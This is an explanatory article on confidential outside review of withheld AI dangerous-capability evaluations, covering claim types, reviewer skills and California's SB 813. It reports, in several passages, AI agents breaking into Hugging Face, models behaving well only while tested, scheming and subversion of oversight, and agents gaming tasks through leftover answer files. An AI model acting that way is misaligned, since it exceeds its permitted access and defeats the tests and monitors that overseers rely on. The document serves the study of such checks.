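# Confidential independent review of AI evaluation methods that are withheld from publication

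## What is withheld and what a confidential reviewer does

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Many publish results when they release a model, but they often withhold some of the questions, prompts or scoring rules. In a confidential independent review, the organisation that ran the test shows the withheld material to a vetted outsider, who promises to keep it secret and then states publicly what they checked and what they concluded. Financial auditors have long worked on similar terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI needs an equivalent, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

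From here on, the *developer* is the company or institute that ran the evaluation and holds the secret material. The *withheld protocol* is any part of the method the developer left out of its public report: questions, prompts, tools, scoring rules, human comparison scores or thresholds. The *reviewer* is the outsider who gets to see the withheld protocol.

### The parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation

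A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that are scored. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that developers ought to report about benchmarks for chemical and biological risk, and illustrates good reporting with sample passages about imaginary tests. Several of those passages fit together into one evaluation, which is a convenient example.

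The worry behind the test is that a model could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen. The group has about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, and is held back by its lack of laboratory skill. The testers therefore want to know whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work as well as someone with a PhD.

The *items* are the questions. The sample has 48, each with about six steps of a laboratory procedure to check for errors. The *prompts and tools* are the instructions the model receives with each question and any software, such as web search, that it may use while answering.

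*Elicitation* is everything the testers do to bring out what the model can do. They choose its prompts and tools, how many attempts and how much computing time it gets, and whether to retrain it beforehand so that it stops refusing dangerous questions. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers did not try very hard, and a reader who has only the score cannot tell which.

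*Scoring* turns answers into a number, and the choice of format can change the finding. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, it reported results on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio, in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. SecureBio later tested both models on the format it recommends, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier format may have plateaued, hiding a difference between the models.

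The *human baseline* is a score achieved by people, for comparison with the model's. In the sample, science undergraduates get 60%. The *threshold* is the score at which the developer would interpret the result differently. The imaginary developer set it at 60% in advance. A score below that counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, while a score of 60% or more counts as minor evidence that it has the skill and means more testing is needed. The *conclusion* is a judgement about risk, which the developer may use to decide whether to release the model.

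Each part depends on the ones before it. If a tenth of the answers in the key were wrong, or if the undergraduates had ten minutes and the model had all day, the conclusion would be much weaker, but readers could not tell from its wording.

### Which parts stay secret, and why

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. None contained a sample question from the chemical and biological benchmarks, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic described one private test of 33 questions as covering biological weapons, including steps in turning an agent into a weapon. Outside readers could not tell from that description whether the questions tested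 recall of facts or reasoning and planning.

Information left out of a report is not always secret, though. Google DeepMind omitted human scores from its report, although other researchers had already published suitable ones. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

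Developers who deliberately withhold material usually do so to prevent misuse, avoid contamination or protect trade secrets. A detailed question about a pathogen, with its answer, can help somebody build a weapon. Questions that reach the open internet can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Elicitation methods may also have commercial value or help an attacker.

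These reasons are strong for questions about pathogens and fairly strong for elicitation. It is harder to see how publishing a threshold could cause harm. OpenAI already set "indicative thresholds" internally when Reed and colleagues wrote, and publishing thresholds would be simpler than any confidential arrangement.

### Reading, rerunning, and running a different test

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) groups several kinds of outside work that serve different purposes. The differences matter a good deal when the developer has kept its method secret.

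In a *desk review*, the reviewer reads the developer's documents, data and transcripts and questions its staff, without running the test again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two versions. In a methodology review, assessors ask whether the test measures what the developer claims, for instance whether a set of biology questions tests the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. In a holistic review, they check the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

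OpenAI chose a methodology review in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst that a malicious user might do. OpenAI judged that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this work, so over several weeks it shared records of the test runs and details of the retraining with outside assessors and collected their recommendations. It changed the retraining process in response and published its reasons for the recommendations it declined. This suggests the review was more than a formality, but the account is OpenAI's own.

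The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a desk review will miss mistakes that appear only when the test is running. A *rerun* can catch them. The reviewer repeats all or part of the developer's own evaluation, using the same questions, prompts and scoring rules and a near-identical version of the model. According to the Forum, reruns often expose errors in the original set-up, surprising sensitivity to small changes of wording, or unnoticed bias in the scoring. They also take a lot of time and computing power, and a model's answers vary from run to run. Assessors therefore tend to repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

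Outsiders can also run a *separate test* of their own instead of examining the developer's method. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, ran its own suite of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the work. The testing was independent and confidential, but it did not review any withheld part of OpenAI's own evaluations.

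A separate test of the model can give good reason to doubt a developer's conclusion, and it may be the most useful check for a reader who only wants to know whether the model is dangerous. But it provides very little evidence about the withheld method. If the model scores 55% on the 48 laboratory questions, under the threshold, and an outsider using different questions also finds it weak, nobody has learned whether the answer key for the 48 questions was right. Nor has anyone learned whether the developer made a serious effort at elicitation, since both teams might have made the same poor effort.

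Disagreement between two results is hardly more informative than agreement when the methods are withheld. SecureBio's later scores undercut the impression that o3 was no better than o1. The question sets differed slightly, but Reed and colleagues could also point to the answer format as a likely cause because OpenAI had disclosed which format it used. If OpenAI had withheld the format, readers would have had two conflicting results and no way to work out why.

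Separate tests can keep both sides' material secret. Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its own memory, so that the testers never received the model and Google never received the questions. This protects the testers' benchmark from contamination, but the developer's own evaluation protocol remains withheld.

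### What each party knows

The developer has the whole protocol. The reviewer has whatever the developer showed them, plus anything else they asked for and received. The public reader has only the developer's report and the reviewer's statement.

The last two can differ widely. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI in July and August 2026 to examine its system for monitoring its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction). OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything removed. METR had been able to give readers more assurance earlier that year, when it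 stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement either, but they know what METR is vouching for.

Readers have to take the reviewer's word for anything in the withheld part. Confidential review moves their trust from the developer, which has a product to sell, to a reviewer with less of a stake in the result. How much this helps depends on who the reviewer is and how much they saw.

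A confidential reviewer reports their findings in an *attestation*, a signed public statement of what they checked, the criteria they used, and what they concluded. Computer engineers, including Trask and colleagues, also use the word for a processor's signed record of the software running on it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestations for details too sensitive to publish. Their checklist deducts no marks if the developer gives those details to an independent party and includes that party's statement in its report.

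The checklist from McCaslin and colleagues grades reporting, however, and they are clear that a developer can satisfy it with a badly flawed evaluation. It therefore matters whether a reviewer has attested to seeing the elicitation details or to the elicitation having followed best practice, which is a much stronger claim. Reed and colleagues have the stronger claim in mind when they propose that a third party verify elicitation and attest to it.

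*Open replication* means that anyone can repeat an evaluation from its published method. Nobody has to select a replicator, and readers need not rely on any one replicator because others can repeat the work. Where it is possible, it is a stronger check than confidential review. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very full report may not make it possible, because a result can depend on a private version of the model or on private tools.

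Journal referees, like confidential reviewers, read a manuscript in confidence, but the paper is then published with its method, so any reader can check it. Referees rarely rerun an experiment and usually sign nothing in public, and science gets by because others can scrutinize the work after publication. A withheld protocol may never be published, so the confidential review could be the only outside scrutiny it ever gets.

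### How the practice reached AI

Separate testing of models came before confidential review of evaluation methods. OpenAI has let outside groups evaluate early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which was housed at the federal standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research, testing and evaluation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most such work the outsiders sent questions to a model through a software interface and saw little of the developer's internal systems. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, but neither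 checked the other's methods.

Outside review of developers' own risk assessments began in 2025, first with gpt-oss and then with METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists its work on both. Brundage and colleagues count the Anthropic review among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four assurance levels they propose. They also found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

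The next step was the *embedded evaluator*, an outside reviewer who works temporarily on the developer's premises and in its systems. Charnock and colleagues date the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. That July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they could not query the model involved. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to make embedded evaluators a regular arrangement, and in November OpenAI announced its first four. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered OpenAI's terms far narrower than the promise.

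Most of this embedded work has concerned agents and the systems that monitor them. As far as is publicly known, outsiders have rarely reviewed a withheld capability test question by question. The closest part of the November programme is the work of the research group Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

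## Choosing the claim the reviewer will check

A reviewer checks a specific claim, a statement about the evaluation that could turn out to be false, against *criteria* for deciding whether it is true. For example, "Our biology test is sound" is too vague to check, but a reviewer could check "We asked the model all 48 questions with the prompts in our protocol, and it scored 55%" against the protocol and the answer key.

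The developer and the reviewer should write both down before the reviewer sees any results. If they wait, they will be tempted to choose whichever claim the evidence supports, and nobody reading the attestation could tell that they had done so.

### Four claims about one test

A developer could ask a reviewer to check any of four claims about the imaginary laboratory test described earlier. The *procedure claim* is that staff followed the protocol. The *accuracy claim* is that the reported score is correct. The *validity claim* is that the test measures what the developer says it measures. The *safety claim* is that the score supports the developer's conclusion about risk.

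Suppose the model attempts each of the 48 questions ten times and gets 264 of the 480 answers right. That is 55%, below the 60% threshold, so the developer concludes that the model could not give a novice much help in a laboratory. A reviewer reads the logs and finds that staff used the right prompts and the right version of the model. She regrades all 480 answers against the key and also counts 264 correct. The procedure and accuracy claims are both true.

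The validity claim could still be false. Each question shows the model a written procedure and asks which steps contain errors. A novice in a real laboratory would start with a symptom, such as cells that died overnight, which is a clue to the cause. A model might be poor at spotting errors without that clue but good at diagnosing a failure that someone describes to it. Alternatively, the model may have refused a quarter of the questions, and the scoring rules may have counted refusals as wrong answers. The score would then partly reflect the model's willingness to answer. Neither fault would change the count of 264, because both are in the protocol that the staff followed.

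The safety claim might fail even if the questions are good. Undergraduates score 60% on this test and the model scores 55%, but if the model tends to be right where the undergraduates are wrong, a student using the model would do much better than a student alone. The model's score is also only five points below the threshold, and a different set of 48 questions of the same kind could easily have moved it by that much.

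A false procedure claim can even be good news. If staff notice the refusals halfway through and retrain the model so that it answers, they have broken their protocol but improved the test.

Validity problems also occur in real tests. In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations, and Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes one of its examples. A model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a test that counts refusals, yet fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic also doubted that single-prompt tests show how models behave in real situations, since a user may lead a model towards harmful information over several messages.

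For agents, the validity claim takes more work to check. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, advises evaluators to examine everything an agent did during a task as well as the outcome, because the agent may have taken a shortcut. An agent that finds the answer in a file the testers left within its reach gets full marks, and the accuracy claim holds even though the score is not valid evidence of the ability being tested.

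A further difficulty with alignment evaluations is that the model may behave well only because it is being tested. A writer on Redwood Research's blog describes two ways to show that such a test would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can check whether the model can fool the test, or they can plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. The writer thinks that current evidence of either kind is weak. If that is right, a reviewer of an alignment test could often confirm the procedure and the score but would have to leave the validity claim open.

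### Which outside work bears on which claim

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessment by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In *confirmation*, the outsider examines the developer's own evaluation, for example through a desk review or a rerun. *Robustness* work includes separate tests and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. In *supplementation*, the outsider provides the developer with expertise or labor, for instance when biosecurity specialists help design a test.

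The Forum does not use the four claims above, but its categories fit them fairly well.

| Claim | Outside work that bears on it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: staff followed the protocol | Confirmation, by a rerun or by reading logs | Whether the protocol was any good |
| Accuracy: the reported score is correct | Confirmation, by a rerun or by regrading | Whether the score means what the developer thinks |
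| Validity: the test measures what it should | Confirmation, by a methodology review | Whether staff ran the test properly |
| Safety: the score supports the conclusion | Confirmation, by a holistic review; robustness work adds evidence | Errors in the records that the reviewer relied on |

The table leaves out supplementation, in which an outsider helps make the evaluation, because it checks none of the claims. A developer that reports working "with leading biosecurity experts" may mean only this kind of help, which readers can easily mistake for a review.

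The Frontier Model Forum gives examples of validity problems to look for. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hunts for a hidden string of text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, may test real hacking ability or only skill at puzzles. A test can be too easy to show when a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability, or so hard that even a dangerous model fails it. The Forum recommends doing methodology reviews early, while the developer can still change the design.

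For the safety claim, the Forum warns reviewers about developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or who assume that attackers would not think of simple techniques. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt development if they cannot. These assumptions include that the developer has considered every serious threat, that the test tasks adequately represent the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers could not justify many of the assumptions well at the time, so their rule would have been very demanding. A reviewer can use this list of assumptions without adopting the rule, because it divides the safety claim into parts the reviewer can examine separately.

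### Apollo Research's claims

Apollo Research tests models for *scheming* (covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals). Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Apollo drew on auditing in other high-stakes industries and called its principles a minimal starting point.

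Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to keep building advanced models safely. They concern *subversion*, a model's attempts to undermine the means by which its developers align and control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally, and that somebody would notice if the model reasoned its way towards it.

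Apollo's claims are about a model and its training, whereas the four claims about the laboratory test are about an evaluation. But Apollo also asks what counts as a "strong" test, which is a question about an evaluation's validity, and the answer depends on criteria.

Apollo's claims also depend on each other. If nobody could detect a model's subversive reasoning, records from internal use that show no attempts at subversion would be poor evidence that it had never attempted any. A single example would falsify the claim about internal use, but an evaluator's failure to find one would not prove it.

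In November OpenAI agreed to a pilot along these lines. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, within agreed limits on access. Mowshowitz quotes the agreed wording from OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and it differs a little from the wording Apollo used in October. Apollo had written that strong tests should suggest the model has no "propensity for subversion" and that subversive reasoning "would be detected". The pilot's claim is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion" and that subversive reasoning "would be detectable".

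These changes may be only tidier phrasing, and they make the claims easier to check, but they also make them weaker. A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends would satisfy the pilot's wording but not Apollo's original. This is a practical worry, since Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave. Readers can compare the two wordings only because Apollo published its own six weeks before it announced the pilot.

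### Who sets the scope

The scope of a review is the set of claims, models, dates and material it covers. In AI, the developer and the reviewer negotiate the scope, and the developer can refuse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal balance of power between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules to rely on.

OpenAI's November agreements give outside reviewers different amounts of freedom to choose what they examine. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may look only at models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. METR will decide for itself what to investigate in one of its two planned assessments, but only within a single training run, OpenAI's largest yet to use reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce plans to look for gaps in OpenAI's evaluations and, in 2027, to study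 how OpenAI uses the results to decide on releases. Transluce's two questions come closest to the validity and safety claims.

Better terms for embedded evaluators would not necessarily give them access to a withheld protocol. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. A developer could follow this recommendation without showing an outsider any of its biology questions.

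A narrow scope is often reasonable because reviewers have limited time, and checking one claim thoroughly is more useful than checking several quickly. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

Readers can mistake a narrow conclusion for a broad one. Suppose the reviewer of the 48 questions signs a truthful statement that the developer followed its protocol and reported the score accurately. If the developer then announces that independent experts have verified its biosecurity evaluation, most people will think this means the model is safe. The reviewer may have no right under the contract to object.

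Testing a model at only one moment can mislead in the same way. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An attestation that the final version passed every test could have been accurate and still not have revealed the break-in.

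### How a reader can spot a narrow scope

Readers learn most by comparing the developer's announcement with the reviewer's own sentence to see whether they make the same claim. Words such as "followed", "in accordance with" and "accurately reported" describe claims about procedure and accuracy. A reviewer who has examined validity or safety will normally name the ability the test measures or the conclusion the evidence supports, and give reasons.

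A careful attestation includes the model version, the dates, the number of questions or records the reviewer examined, and who picked them. If the reviewer read ten of the 48 questions and the developer chose them, the attestation covers only those ten, which are probably not the worst. A reader should also check that the version reviewed is the one on sale.

A review that lists no limits is a bad sign, since hardly any review covers everything. Apollo has said that both of its reports on OpenAI will include the questions it could not assess, according to Mowshowitz. Another bad sign is a conclusion that states no criteria or uses the developer's own unpublished standards as its criteria. The Forum describes confirmation partly as checking that evaluations "match internal requirements", and those requirements could be very weak.

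### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants have had to settle this question for work outside financial audits, such as checking a company's report of its carbon emissions. Their international standard for that work, ISAE 3000, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Each requirement rules out a problem that could easily arise in a review of the 48 questions.

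Criteria are *relevant* if they help readers with the decision they face. Whether staff filed the logs correctly is of little use to someone who wants to know if the model could help make a pathogen. Criteria are *complete* if they include everything that would change the reader's mind. Criteria for the laboratory test that covered the answer key but not elicitation would be incomplete.

*Reliable* criteria lead different reviewers to much the same answer. "Elicitation was adequate" is not reliable, because experts can disagree about what counts as adequate. "The developer retrained the model until it refused fewer than one question in a hundred, and gave it web search" is much more reliable. *Neutral* criteria do not favor a particular result. A developer violates this requirement if it sets the pass mark after seeing the score or counts refusals as evidence of inability. *Understandable*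 criteria make sense to the people who will rely on the attestation, including officials and journalists with no training in biology.

The claims readers care about most tend to be harder to check reliably. Reviewers can agree quite easily on whether staff followed a protocol, but validity and safety take judgement. Even an honest developer and reviewer will therefore drift towards claims that are easy to settle. One way to resist this is to split the hard claims into parts, as with Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions, and write a criterion for each. The reviewer will still have to make some judgements, and can explain them.

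Reviewers of AI evaluations have few ready-made criteria. The Forum noted in August 2025 that technical standards for evaluating dangerous capabilities did not exist, and the checklist from McCaslin and colleagues covers only reporting. For now, developers and reviewers largely have to write their own criteria.

ISAE 3000 also expects the criteria to be available to the people who will read the conclusion. The criteria can usually be shared without revealing a secret protocol. For example, the criterion "two biologists with laboratory experience independently confirmed every answer in the key" reveals nothing about the questions.

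## Who qualifies as a reviewer

Reviewers need different skills for different criteria. Confirming the answer key to the 48 laboratory questions requires a biologist, and judging the developer's elicitation requires someone who has done elicitation. Readers of the attestation can't see the reviewer's work, so they need some other reason to believe the reviewer was competent.

### The skills a review takes

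A reviewer needs subject knowledge of the danger being tested for. A biologist with years of laboratory experience can tell whether a step that the answer key marks as an error really is one, and whether it would stop a novice. Someone who has only read about the procedure may not be able to. This knowledge does not carry over well from one danger to another. In June 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that a qualified third party test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. A virologist would be little help in testing for any of these except biological weapons.

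*Evaluation engineering* is the skill of running tests on models and noticing when a test has gone wrong. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, published a useful guide to it for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide lists faults that an average score can hide. The company hosting the model may be running a compressed or wrongly configured version that performs worse than the real one. If a second model does the grading, it may grade differently than people would. Evaluators find such faults by reading transcripts and checking a sample of the grades by hand.

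Testers often try out prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, so the prompts end up fitted to those questions. The network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The remedy is to set some questions aside until the end, and the guide suggests 20% to 30% as a starting point. For the laboratory test, the reported score would then be based on 10 to 14 questions.

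An experienced engineer also knows whether a mistake raises or lowers the score. Tuning prompts on all 48 questions would probably overstate the model's capabilities, which is the safer error in a safety test. Configuring the model badly understates them, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

*Statistics* matters most when a score is close to a threshold, as it is here. If the developer treats the model's 480 answers as separate pieces of evidence, the standard error of the 55% score is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 480), or about 2.3 percentage points. The standard error measures how far chance might move the score. The 60% threshold is more than two standard errors above the score, so the model looks safely below it.

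But the 480 answers are ten attempts at each of 48 questions, and a model that gets a question right once will usually get it right again. If the ten attempts were nearly identical, the developer would have only about 48 independent pieces of evidence. The standard error would then be √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 48), or about 7.2 points, and the threshold would be well within the margin of error. The actual standard error is somewhere between that and the figure for 480 independent answers, and a statistician could work it out from the logs.

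Finally, reviewers need to practise *secure handling*, because a leak could leave the public worse off than if nobody had reviewed the test. A reviewer might expose the 48 questions and their answers by pasting them into a commercial chatbot to check a detail. Reviewers have to know how to work on machines with no internet connection and which notes they may keep. They also have to notice when a sentence in their report would reveal a question.

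### Teams and government institutes

Few organisations have all of these skills, because people learn them in different professions. A university virology laboratory may never have tested a language model, and a group of software engineers may not know biology or how to handle pathogens safely.

Reviewers also need skill in assurance itself, which AI specialists tend to overlook. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent checks on AI, describes two communities that each have half of what is needed. One understands independence, evidence, and what it means to stand behind a written opinion, and the other understands how AI systems fail. The paper quotes Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, as writing that neither community has yet fully engaged with the other's work.

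Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise subcontract or form consortia. However, specialists who check separate parts of an evaluation can miss faults that involve more than one part. Suppose a biologist checks the 48 questions and the key while an engineer checks the logs. The engineer sees that the model refused a quarter of the questions and that the scoring rules counted refusals as wrong, as the protocol required. The biologist never sees the logs. Each could approve their own part in good faith, and nobody would point out that the score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of biology.

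Brundage and colleagues also propose that developers show the most sensitive information only to some of the team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This limits the damage from a leak, but fewer people see the whole evaluation. A mixed team therefore needs at least one member who can see everything and knows enough about each field to ask the others difficult questions.

Government institutes can fill part of the gap. They can hire scientists from several fields, clear them to see state secrets about weapons, and pay them without charging the developer. The British and American institutes have also published much of the practical advice on elicitation and reading transcripts that the network's guide draws on. However, an institute answers to its own government, which may want the country's AI companies to do well. Readers in other countries may also be reluctant to trust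 its reviews.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers have so far been clearer about who decides that a reviewer qualifies than about what the reviewer has to prove.

In Europe, the developer decides who qualifies as a reviewer. AI companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires companies that sign to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company may go without outside evaluators if it shows, partly with benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

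The second exemption lets a developer skip review if it can't find a qualified reviewer, but the developer does the searching and may prefer to avoid review. The European think tank interface wanted to allow the exemption only after a four-week search had failed. It also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators for competence, independence and integrity, rather than let developers decide who qualifies.

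The exemption for similar models has a different problem. If the benchmark that makes two models look alike has a faulty answer key, nobody outside the company may ever find out. Even a company that claims neither exemption could commission a separate test and keep its own 48 questions private.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of "independent verification organizations". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines them as auditors with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify, and has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria.

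The statute requires the agency to consider at least four things. Two concern independence and conflicts of interest. The others are whether the organisation can assess risks and identify the right metrics and methods, and whether it employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The agency will have to decide how much expertise is sufficient. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they intend to use, so officials will have something concrete to judge.

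The four criteria for designation do not include secure handling. It is mentioned only as "lapses in cybersecurity", which the agency must consider when suspending or terminating a designation. For reviewers of pathogen questions, security should be checked before designation, because a leak is hard to undo. The agency can still add security to its entry criteria, because the four are a minimum.

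According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), early drafts of the law would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. Legislators later considered a commission, then settled on the agency and dropped the legal protection. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. A badly chosen reviewer will therefore do less damage than under the early drafts, but developers also have less reason to care whether reviewers are well chosen.

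A second law, AB 1405, became law on the same day. It requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must supply specified information and the agency sets an annual fee. The summary mentions no examination or other test of skill. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules or refer the case for enforcement. The register should therefore help deter dishonesty, but an auditor who knows no statistics could presumably join it.

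AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules, on certain conditions. The exemption is reasonable because accountants already answer to a state board. An accountancy licence is good evidence that someone can do the assurance half of a reviewer's job, but it doesn't show that they can judge elicitation.

Demand for reviewers may grow before any of these tests has a track record. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, the year California's criteria are due. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors.

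The network's guide is also voluntary, and it sets no criteria for who qualifies. It covers existing automated evaluations, so it suits a reviewer rerunning a developer's test. It doesn't cover building new evaluations, interpreting results, tests that need specialist judgement, or *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. A reviewer who followed it carefully could run the 48 questions properly, but would need other expertise to judge whether 55% supports the developer's conclusion about risk.

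### Ways of proving competence

*Accreditation* means that a recognised body examines reviewers against a standard and approves them. California already accredits people who check companies' greenhouse gas reports. For example, the California Air Resources Board's *Executive Order H-24-145* accredits one named person as a lead verifier. Under the California Code of Regulations (2019), verifiers of certain fuel reports must also be accredited as specialists in oil and gas systems. Officials may ask for more evidence of competence.

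Both features would suit AI. If the state approved only firms, a firm could win approval with its best people and then send its most junior ones. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar to the specialist rule, with several tiers of certificate and separate endorsements for each specialty. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

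Accreditation works well when examiners agree on what counts as good work. Unlike accountants, AI evaluators are still arguing about their standards. A certificate issued now might show only that the holder follows a procedure that evaluators will consider inadequate in two years.

For now, most people judge reviewers by their track record, meaning their publications, past clients and reputation. Fathom reports that a large company looking for an evaluator calls one of a handful of recognised names. Brown told Fathom that clients cannot tell who is able to do the work, because an impressive professional profile may hide a lack of practical experience. At an earlier workshop, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of a clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and in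 what areas.

Track record is a particularly weak guide to choosing reviewers for confidential work, because outsiders can't check the reviewers' judgments. If a reviewer misses a faulty answer key that nobody else will ever see, their reputation is undamaged, and the next developer may hire them because of it.

*Proficiency tests* measure the skill directly. Medical laboratories take them by analysing samples whose contents the organisers already know. An AI version would give candidates a complete evaluation, with items, prompts, logs and scores, in which the organisers had planted errors such as wrong answers in the key, a grader that marks refusals as failures, or logs from the wrong model version. The organisers would count how many errors each candidate found and how many sound parts they wrongly criticised, because otherwise a candidate who criticised everything would get full marks.

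If a candidate finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so one test this short cannot distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. A longer test would also help readers interpret real reviews. If a reviewer who reliably finds 80% of errors reports eight in a real evaluation, there were probably about ten, and about two remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder, because the organisers can plant only the errors they have thought of.

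Planted errors also work better for testing whether candidates can check the procedure and accuracy claims, which have right answers, than for testing whether they can assess if the 48 questions measure what a novice needs. That is a matter of judgement, so the organisers would have no answer key. They could have several experts grade candidates' written reasons, but the experts would sometimes disagree.

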